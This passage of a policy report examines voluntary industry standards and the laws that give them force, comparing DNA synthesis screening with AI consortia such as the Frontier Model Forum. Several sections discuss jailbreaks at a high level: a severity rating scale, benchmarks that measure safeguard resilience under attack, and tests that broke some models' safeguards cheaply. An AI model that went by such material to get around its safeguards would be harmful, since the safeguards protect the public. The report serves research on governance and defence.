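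Staying outside the consortium also becomes more attractive as DNA gets cheaper, because the experts' time needed for screening does not get cheaper too. If screening costs $5 an order, it adds 5 percent to a $100 order but 25 percent to a $20 one.

IGSC membership does not guarantee that a firm screens well. A company must demonstrate that it can screen before it joins, but the consortium does not require later retesting, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). In 2024 three researchers reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to fill test orders that the researchers considered dangerous. Twelve of the companies were IGSC members. The consortium said that its members had screened correctly and called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from people linked to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute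 of Technology. Both sides may be partly right, since a firm can follow its protocol exactly and still ship something risky if the protocol is too narrow or relies too heavily on a customer's reputation.

### From guidance to conditions on funding

In 2010, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance for suppliers of synthetic DNA. It listed warning signs in a customer's behaviour and the federal officials to contact about a suspicious order. Some in the industry thought the guidance demanded less than they were already doing. A 2015 review found that compliance was widespread, and noted that the government could strengthen compliance by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened.

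Each new document borrowed from earlier ones. The consortium revised its protocol in 2017 partly to help firms comply with the guidance. In 2023 the department extended its guidance to resellers, research institutions and the makers of benchtop machines that print DNA, and adopted the consortium's idea that only "bona fide" researchers should receive the most sensitive sequences. NIST led the American advisers to an ISO group that published an international standard on DNA synthesis in 2024. The standard includes the broader definition of a dangerous sequence that US officials had begun to use.

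The White House finally took up the funding idea in a 2024 framework, but suppliers only had to attest to their own compliance. President Trump withdrew the framework in May 2025 and ordered a replacement within about three months. The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime some researchers did not know which guidance applied to them.

The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an assessment by a non-profit that campaigns for wider screening, describes a considerably tougher system. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, whose screening tools NIST must verify. NIST will also test the suppliers itself. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation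 can count against a whole institution. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work.

Privately funded buyers are still not covered. A supplier that serves both markets may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers gains nothing from certification. Two bills in Congress would cover the whole US market, and major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation of this kind. They have a commercial reason to, because a universal rule would impose the same costs on competitors that now skip the checks. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a rule could also entrench these companies, since large firms can more easily afford to comply.

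Britain published guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024, but Mehta and Hopkins still classed it as voluntary two years later, and it had no equivalent of the American funding condition to back it. In August 2026 the government was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene-production technology, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026). The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would go further by requiring every business selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with penalties of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue.

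National rules can also reach foreign suppliers, because American buyers make perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases. But the consortium reaches foreign suppliers too. China has no national screening guidance, yet large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and attested that they screen.

### Outsiders, penalties and the effect of officials

| | Electricity | DNA synthesis |
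|---|---|---|
| Who stayed outside | At first nobody had to comply; later, many smaller solar and battery plants fell outside the compulsory rules | Many smaller suppliers, and firms in countries without screening rules |
| Cost of ignoring the voluntary standard | Disapproval from other companies | Damage to reputation, and legal liability if the firm supplied controlled material to the wrong buyer |
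| Cost under official rules | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Loss of US federal funding for the buyer |
| Officials' effect on the text | FERC sends drafts back and orders new ones | Government guidance and the industry protocol shaped each other |
| Officials' effect on coverage | The rules bind companies across the main grid | US rules cover federally funded purchases; UK guidance binds nobody |
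| Officials' effect on enforcement | Penalties since 2007 | NIST tests and funding penalties, in full force from October 2027 |

Compulsory standards, better monitoring tools and much closer public attention all reached power companies within a few years, so nobody can say how much the fines contributed. The absence of a known attack with synthetic DNA doesn't prove that screening works, since few people may have tried. Researchers are also more likely to study voluntary schemes that governments later replaced than ones that worked quietly, so these two cases, like the nuclear and aviation ones, can't show how often voluntary schemes fail.

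These cases do show that officials can improve a standard's text long before they improve compliance with it. DNA suppliers had government guidance for 14 years before the White House attached a funding condition. In that time the protocol became broader, but small firms still screened unevenly. The power industry had measurable standards in early 2005 but no specific penalties for breaking them until 2007. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which examines seven American security regimes, reaches a similar judgement. It expects firms to comply less with a certification scheme run by AI developers than with government-enforced rules, and expects such a scheme to set softer requirements to avoid putting firms off. But it also suggests that firms may follow rules more faithfully if they helped to write them. The electricity arrangement tries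 to keep that advantage by having industry draft the standards and FERC decide whether they are good enough.

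## What AI consortia have produced and whether firms follow it

The DNA suppliers' protocol was fairly precise about what members should do. AI developers have published dozens of documents and signed several sets of promises since 2023, but few are precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a firm has followed them.

### Mostly descriptions of what members already do

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, as well as comments on US government drafts. No brief or report title contains the word "standard" or "requirement", while "preliminary", "emerging" and "taxonomy" are common. The table sorts some of these briefs and reports, along with a rating framework that the Forum released later in the year.

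| Kind of text | Examples from the Forum | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Description of practice | Report on risk thresholds (June 2025); brief on security practices for AI agents (June 2026) | Whether firms really do what the text describes |
| Recommendation | Briefs on best practices for safety evaluations and on basic security (both July 2024) | Whether a firm follows the advice, if it discloses enough |
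| Method of measurement | Rating framework for cyber jailbreaks (late 2026) | Whether different people get the same result |
| Testable requirement | None so far | Nothing yet |

Four of the technical reports date from 2025 and follow the steps of a developer's own safety policy, which the Forum calls a frontier AI framework. They cover how to assess a model's capabilities (April), where to set risk thresholds and how to reduce the risk (both June), and how to use outside assessors (August). Each firm writes its own framework and can change it.

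The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes itself as a survey. All six Forum members had frameworks, and each covered at least two of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber-attacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. The frameworks generally work in two steps. A model reaches an "enabling capability threshold" when it can do something that might make extreme harm possible, such as biology at the level of a PhD scientist. The firm then adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it.

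That judgement needs a point of comparison, and the members had chosen different ones. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon measured how much a model added to what people could already do with other tools. A fixed baseline is consistent, but a firm that keeps to one may fall behind less careful rivals. Measuring only what each model adds allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose five firms each refuse to release a model that adds more than 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each releases one that adds 2. The chance rises by about 10 points even though every firm has kept to its rule.

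The Forum left the choice of baseline as "an open question" that would benefit from common practices. A minimum standard would have to specify one, because firms that measure risk against different baselines cannot agree on how much risk is acceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) credits the Forum with "a key role in pioneering" frameworks, but the dates suggest a smaller one. Frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published one and METR, a research organisation, published a primer on the idea. The Forum published its first brief devoted to them in November 2024, months after developers had promised governments at a summit in Seoul to write them. The Forum probably gave firms a common vocabulary and helped the idea spread. It also reports distributing more than $10 million in research grants, some of which supported a new test of AI models'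 abilities in virology. The test may prove more useful than another survey, because rules about biological risk can't work without good tests.

### Private warnings between rivals

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models, and dangerous capabilities. A firm that discovers a way around its safeguards can warn a rival whose model may have the same flaw, without telling attackers. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, the Forum's mandate was to connect industry, civil society and government, but only member firms signed the agreement.

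The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* states that members had "successfully shared" information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It does not give the number of warnings, name any firms or describe a flaw that a warning helped to fix. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, notes the same lack of detail in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies.

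Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing flaws would help attackers, but the Forum could report how many warnings its members exchanged and how long repairs took. Until it does, outsiders cannot confirm that the arrangement works, which is also true of INPO's confidential ratings. The Forum also describes the agreement as voluntary and says it "enables" firms to share, so a member that stays silent about an embarrassing weakness may not be breaking any promise. The Forum plans to test sharing with non-member developers and to build more channels to governments as needed.

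### A common scale for cyber jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a reproducible way of getting an AI model to give help that its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks range from those with little practical use to those that could give an attacker dangerous abilities, and developers have judged their severity for themselves. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that when outside researchers report a jailbreak, companies dispute how serious it is, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, and so has close experience of the problem and an interest in seeing researchers' reports taken seriously.

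The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents the Forum's most concrete product so far, version 1.0 of a method for comparing jailbreaks that could help with cyber-attacks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (10 November 2026), Ferreira likened the method to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

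An assessor scores each jailbreak in four categories and combines the scores. Anthropic had published a draft scale with four very similar categories earlier in 2026. The Forum's announcement does not mention it, but the resemblance suggests that the Forum drew on it. Anthropic's explanations give a good idea of what each category is for.

| Forum's category | Nearest part of Anthropic's draft | Question for the assessor |
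|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does an attack still require? |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the method? |

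In Anthropic's draft, the four scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think it is too low for the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0, whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

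That is sensible for a security team deciding what to repair first. It would be a weak basis for a minimum standard, because a jailbreak that nobody had fixed could get a lower rating just because a careless competitor had released a model that offers everyone the same help. If the Forum's version measures capability gain in the same way, it has risk creep built in.

The Forum's staff and security experts from its member companies wrote the framework, according to Anthropic's statement in the announcement. Executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised it there. The announcement has no statement from Meta, though Meta does not necessarily disagree. It also names no public body as a participant, but officials may have influenced the framework indirectly, since Anthropic says it received government feedback on its draft. Governments have a use for such a scale.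 In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Officials with that power must be able to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one, and Anthropic published its draft partly so that developers and governments could discuss the danger in consistent terms.

Anyone can comment on the Forum's framework until 21 December 2026. The Forum will then review the comments "in consultation with our members" and decide which to use. Nobody outside the Forum can send the text back, whereas the energy regulator FERC can send back a draft from the power industry.

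The Forum also plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If two assessors each called 20 percent of jailbreaks severe but chose them at random, they would still agree on 68 percent of cases, mostly because both call most jailbreaks minor (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). An agreement rate of 75 percent would then be poor. Even perfect agreement would not show that the ratings are right, because assessors trained on the same guide can share its mistakes. A harder and more important test is therefore whether higher ratings reflect greater risk, which the Forum says it will also examine.

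The scale could settle some of the arguments over severity that Gleave describes, but the announcement does not commit any member to fix a jailbreak of a given severity by a given date, or to tell anyone about it.

### AILuminate, a benchmark that yields a grade

MLCommons, the larger engineering consortium, has produced a safety benchmark called AILuminate, which puts potentially harmful requests to a model and grades the responses. A companion benchmark, still at version 0.5, repeats the test with various kinds of jailbreak and uses the same grading rubric. MLCommons calls the difference between the two results the "resilience gap". If a model responded safely to 98 percent of requests without jailbreaks and 80 percent with them, its gap would be 18 percentage points.

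None of the 39 models that MLCommons tested did as well under attack as in ordinary use. All of them would have failed a rule that allowed no gap between the two, so anyone who wanted to turn the benchmark into a minimum standard would have to decide how large a gap to accept, a decision MLCommons leaves to others.

AILuminate grades a model, whereas the Forum's framework grades one particular way of attacking a model. Both matter, because risk depends on how often safeguards fail and how much damage each failure could do. A buyer could write an AILuminate grade into a contract today, but not a survey of common practice. But a grade covers only the requests and attacks in the benchmark. Developers can improve their results by preparing for those, and real attackers can try others.

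### Promises to the White House

The Forum mostly doesn't ask firms to promise anything in its documents, so the best evidence about adherence comes from promises that developers made to governments. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models with outside help, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what models can do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

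Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent, compared with about 50 percent expected from random scoring. The whole team settled the other cases by discussion and blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording. One commitment, for example, is to work on "protecting children", with no definition of what would count.

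Companies earned 53 percent of the points on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

| Companies | Number | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, all of which signed in July 2023 | 6 | 74.4 |
| Inflection, which signed in July 2023 but was not a member | 1 | 36.7 |
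| Companies that signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6 |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 1 | 13.3 |

The members' lead is weak evidence that the Forum works because, as in Responsible Care, members differed from other firms before they joined. They were among the richest and most publicly visible developers. Amazon and Meta had belonged to the Forum for only seven months when the scoring period ended. Inflection's low score suggests that signing early does not by itself explain the members' lead, though this is only one company. Forum membership also directly produced a little of the lead, since it largely decided who earned the point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. That point adds 3 percentage points to a company's score, and the gap between members and non-members was 34.

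Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, which had less to protect because it let anyone download the weights of its main models. Wang and colleagues report the average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, and the lower figure fits their scores for individual companies. No firm earned full marks, although the Forum had published its brief on basic security practices five months before the scoring period ended.

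A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights but kept quiet about its defences for fear of helping thieves. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to disclose what they did. Yet for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one firm had published some evidence. Other scores were generous. Every company earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all 16 belonged to the consortium that NIST had set up, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that firms used it to give the government non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through separate agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

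Relying on public disclosure can therefore make a firm look worse or better than it is, and it cannot show what the commitments changed. All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. The White House had not asked firms to report on what they changed, but Wang and colleagues recommend that firms publish such a report within months of making a commitment, explaining what they did differently because of it.

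### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks they produced

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, developers agreed to publish a framework and set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the firm reduced them. It should also be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum had counted more than a dozen firms with published frameworks by June 2025, and its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) confirms that every member has one that covers advanced cyber threats. The Future of Life Institute found that the French developer Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, still had no framework two years later. Mistral received a bad grade but no other penalty.

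The institute's index is the most recent broad comparison, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every subject. One set of grades covers the written frameworks, and another covers risk assessment, which focuses on the tests firms have carried out rather than their stated plans.

| Company | Published framework | Grade for framework | Grade for risk assessment |
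|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | D− |
| Z.ai | No | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

Firms with better frameworks also tend to test more, so the documents reflect some actual practice. But the grades don't show that writing a framework led any firm to test more, since a company that already cared about testing would find a framework easier to write. The index leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members. Small differences between grades mean little, because the experts chose their own weights for the indicators and the institute is not neutral. Elsewhere in the index, it credits companies for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.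 The institute also acknowledges that it has to take companies' official reports as true, although five of the nine companies added to the public record by answering its questionnaire.

Some findings about conduct hold despite these doubts. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model in the comparison. Such a trial compares people who attempt a dangerous task with the model's help with people who attempt it without, and it is the most direct way to learn whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the model was already widely used inside the company. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its own safety evaluations, and some paid the outsiders who tested their models.

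### Weaker promises to stop

As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, the five companies with frameworks published fuller versions. Google DeepMind's framework now covers AI systems that manipulate people, and Meta's has more detail about how a disaster might happen. The Future of Life Institute says that, over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold.

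Anthropic's change stood out most because its framework had been the model for others. In February 2026 it replaced binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry, which it has not committed to following on its own. One of the institute's experts judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The Frontier Model Forum had already described several such conditions in its 2025 report on thresholds. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model without comparable protection. To do so, it had to confirm that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic had a similar clause and promised to argue for regulation if it ever used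 the clause.

There is a serious case for such clauses. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the dangerous capability still arrives, and the most cautious firm loses its influence over how that happens. Google's framework states that the "social value" of some safeguards is much smaller if only some firms apply them. In the three-firm example, too, an honest firm loses money unless its rivals comply.

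The clauses make each firm's safeguards depend on those of the least careful firm, which may not belong to any consortium. If a developer outside the Forum released a powerful model with poor safeguards, several members could have grounds to relax theirs at the same time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises to remain more careful than the rival would limit the damage, but the two companies could keep those promises with weak safeguards if the rival's were weaker. The Forum can do little about this because it has no power over non-members.

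In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive did too. All three made a pause conditional on other leading developers, in China as well as the United States, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. They did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, all of which a shared standard would have to settle.

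A firm can weaken its promises without weakening its conduct. Anthropic may test its models as thoroughly as before, and a firm that keeps a strict clause in its framework may never intend to use it. But critics, employees and customers can no longer hold these four companies to their earlier commitments.

### How close any text comes to a minimum standard

The Seoul commitments come closest. They commit each signatory to publish a framework, which anyone can check, and most leading Western developers have done so. But each firm sets its own thresholds, just as each chemical company in Responsible Care set its own targets, so two firms can both comply while accepting very different risks. The commitments also don't stop a signatory from rewriting its framework when the thresholds become inconvenient.

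Numerical thresholds alone would not solve this. xAI's framework is unusual in setting them for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but the institute's experts still considered them "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release. A working minimum standard needs a numerical threshold, a consequence for breaching it, and someone other than the developer to check both. The Forum's jailbreak scale could provide the basis for the first such standard if members agreed, for example, to contain any jailbreak with the highest rating within two days and to let an outside assessor confirm the rating.

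Writing a testable minimum does not appear to be the main obstacle. In July 2026 FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, published one built entirely from defences that some developers already used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards of two leading models held up in FAR.AI's tests, while those of two other models, one made by Forum member Google, were broken for less than $300 each. Forum membership had evidently not brought every member up to the level its peers had reached.

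## How laws give force to industry standards

A developer can ignore even a testable minimum standard, such as FAR.AI's, without legal penalty. A law can make ignoring a standard expensive, often without copying the standard into a statute. In the three-firm example, a firm would comply only if recognition was worth more than $6 million a year. Legislators and officials can make recognition valuable in five main ways.

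| Route | What the law does | What a firm risks by ignoring the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in law | Requires firms to follow a named standard | Fines or a ban on selling the product |
| Presumption of compliance | Treats a firm that follows the standard as meeting a legal duty, unless somebody shows otherwise | The work of proving compliance another way |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Lets a court consider the standard when deciding whether a firm was careless | A higher chance of losing a lawsuit |
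| Procurement condition | Limits government purchases to firms that follow the standard | Loss of government contracts |
| Duty to explain | Makes firms publish how they use standards | Criticism, and penalties for misleading the public |

A standard is compulsory for every firm a law covers only if that law refers to it. A regulator cannot enforce a promise that has none of these routes behind it. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan for independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitments were "morally binding".

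### Standards as evidence in court

When someone sues a developer for carelessness, the court must decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Common industry practice helps to answer that question but does not settle it. In the 1932 US case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs then carried radios that could have picked up the weather warnings, but the appeals court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry may be too slow to take a sensible precaution.

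A weak consortium standard might therefore give its members little protection. An injured person could use a strict one against a firm outside the consortium, to show that better precautions were feasible.

California has written a similar rule into its AI law. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the act, which the governor signed in September. The state will designate independent organisations to assess AI risks. The fact that a developer has been audited against a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, and developers do not have to hire an auditor. The state must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

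California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a much stronger reward in the first version of the bill, which offered full civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. For a developer that expects one $100 million lawsuit every ten years, with a 50 percent chance of losing, immunity would be worth $5 million a year. An audit that reduced the chance of losing to 40 percent would be worth only $1 million a year. Neither reward alone would be enough to make a firm in the three-firm example comply, but the weaker one still lets injured people sue. Immunity would also have removed much of the developer's reason to be more careful than the certificate required.

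### The US preference for consensus standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards", written outside government, in their rules and purchases whenever practical. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how in its revised Circular A-119 (OMB, 2016). An agency that writes its own standard when a consensus standard exists must send OMB its reasons through NIST.

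This gives industry standards an advantage, but agencies keep much of their freedom. They can reject a standard as impractical if it would be ineffective or fail to meet their needs, and they still decide how much risk is acceptable. They should also consider whether small firms can comply and whether fees keep public interest groups out of the drafting. Methods of measurement and testing ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective judgements. An agency could therefore accept a well-tested way of rating jailbreaks more easily than an industry's view of how much catastrophic risk is tolerable.

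The circular also says that if a consensus body is likely to produce a suitable standard in time, an agency should take part or follow its progress instead of writing a rival standard. This avoids duplication, but unless the agency sets a deadline, a developer that wants no rule could use the unfinished draft to delay an official one.

To count as a consensus body, an organisation needs the qualities in the table. The Frontier Model Forum has few of them.

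| Test | What the circular requires | The Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, under transparent procedures | Only firms that develop frontier models or deploy them at scale can join |
| Balance | A broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates | Member firms pay for it and their representatives oversee it |
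| Due process | Public written procedures, notice of meetings, time to review drafts, access to others' objections and a fair way to resolve them | Anyone can comment on the jailbreak framework, but the Forum decides with its members which comments to use |
| Appeals | Impartial handling of complaints about procedure | Its outline of its governance mentions only the executive director and the members' board |
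| Consensus | General agreement after fair consideration of objections | Members may agree, but outsiders have no say in whether they do |

The Forum clearly fails on openness and balance, and probably on appeals. MLCommons comes closer because volunteers can work on its safety tests, but one would still need to examine its voting rules.

An agency could still use a Forum text. The five tests are factors to weigh when it chooses a standard, and where no suitable consensus standard exists, it can use one from another kind of body. A text also qualifies if a consensus body later adopts it, so the Forum could write a standard privately and then take it to an open committee. That would answer the objection about process only if the committee had the time and expertise to change the text.

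Federal employees need their agency's authorization to represent it on a standards committee. They can vote, chair meetings and serve on boards unless the law or their agency forbids it. They must avoid even the appearance of undue influence, and their participation does not commit the government to the result. OMB encourages agencies to tell the public when they may use a forthcoming standard in an important rule.

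A criminal conflict-of-interest law also restricts officials' work for outside organisations, including serving on their boards. In 1998 the Justice Department concluded that officials could serve on boards engaged in the standard-setting that Congress had told agencies to join. Congress's instruction covered consensus bodies, so an official on the board of a members-only consortium might not have the same protection.

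### California's duty to explain

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

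The act does not define or list those best practices, so each developer can decide whether a Forum brief counts. A California Assembly analysis noted that the bill only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could apparently comply by explaining that it had considered the Forum's advice on safety tests and rejected it.

The law has more force once a firm has accepted a standard. A large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Suppose a framework states that outside experts will test every new model before release, as a consortium recommends. If the developer skips the tests, it breaks state law, even though the consortium itself can't punish it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

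That penalty is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and one fine would not make a firm in the three-firm example comply. The developer can also drop the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore makes it harder to break a promise secretly than to withdraw it openly. Still, the published justification gives customers and legislators something to challenge, which they would not have if the firm changed its practice quietly.

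*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, describes the law as a bargain in which developers, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies gain the means to check their claims. The report finds that much still depends on how California implements the law, including which companies it covers, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort through incident reports. It concludes that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since changed jobs, including one who moved to Anthropic and another who moved to the California office that receives the incident reports.

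The usefulness of the clause on best practices will depend largely on how much detail California requires. A developer might write only that it "takes account of industry best practices", which nobody could check, or it might list each practice and explain every departure from it. If California required the list and explanations, outsiders could compare developers practice by practice, and a firm that was alone in rejecting a practice would have to defend its decision.

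From the start, critics wanted more than disclosure. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that federal agencies should be able to start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures drawn from the industry's own commitments. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, but according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these too centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

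California's government now wants to go further. Eight days after the Carnegie report came out, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. The legislature would have to pass a law to make most of this compulsory. If it did, an industry text could still supply the technical detail, but developers could no longer reject the text just by explaining why.

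### Harmonised standards in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives stronger recognition to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method satisfies the law. For most companies the standard is therefore the cheapest way to comply, and many treat it as almost compulsory.

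European courts have responded by treating these private texts partly as law. In *James Elliott* (2016), a builder sued its stone supplier after pyrite in the stone beneath an Irish building swelled and damaged the building. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the relevant harmonised standard was part of EU law, so the Court could interpret it. It also ruled that the presumption of conformity did not decide whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract. By the same reasoning, an AI company that satisfied a regulator by following a standard might still lose a customer's lawsuit.

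If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it. In 2024 two non-profit organisations persuaded the Court that an overriding public interest justified releasing four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which the Commission had refused to give them. The ruling weakened the case for keeping such texts behind a paywall. People who read a finished standard still cannot tell from it who shaped it. Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, took up that problem in November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

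The larger problem so far has been delay. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI, which includes systems for recruitment and credit scoring. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one that August. Companies were facing legal duties from August 2026 without the standards that were supposed to explain how to meet them.

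In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Among the reasons given in the amending law are the missing standards and slow preparations by national governments. The first harmonised AI standard appeared in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline. It is EN 18286:2026, on quality management, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards in the request were still unfinished.

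The committees had to turn broad legal language about risks to people's rights into technical requirements, which was difficult even without commercial conflict, so the postponement does not show that companies delayed the standards deliberately. But it gives companies a reason to delay next time. In the bargaining example, the lenient firm conceded because the fallback law was fairly strict, and that pressure disappears if unfinished standards can postpone the law itself. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission write "common specifications" when the standards bodies do not deliver. Following these also brings a presumption of conformity.

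None of this yet applies to frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It referred developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### When competitors may act together

When competing firms write a standard together, they are making an agreement that can break competition law. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others under a "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the gains. A company that proves an illegal agreement harmed it can collect three times its losses.

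A shared test method is unlikely to cause antitrust problems, but an agreement among members not to release models above a certain danger level is riskier because it keeps products off the market. A safety purpose helps explain such an agreement but does not always excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding because low prices would endanger the public.

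The leading case on manipulated votes, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), concerned pipes that protect electrical wiring. A private fire-safety association published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted. When the association was due to vote on approving plastic pipe at its annual meeting, makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. It lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and a jury set its losses at $3.8 million, before the damages were tripled.

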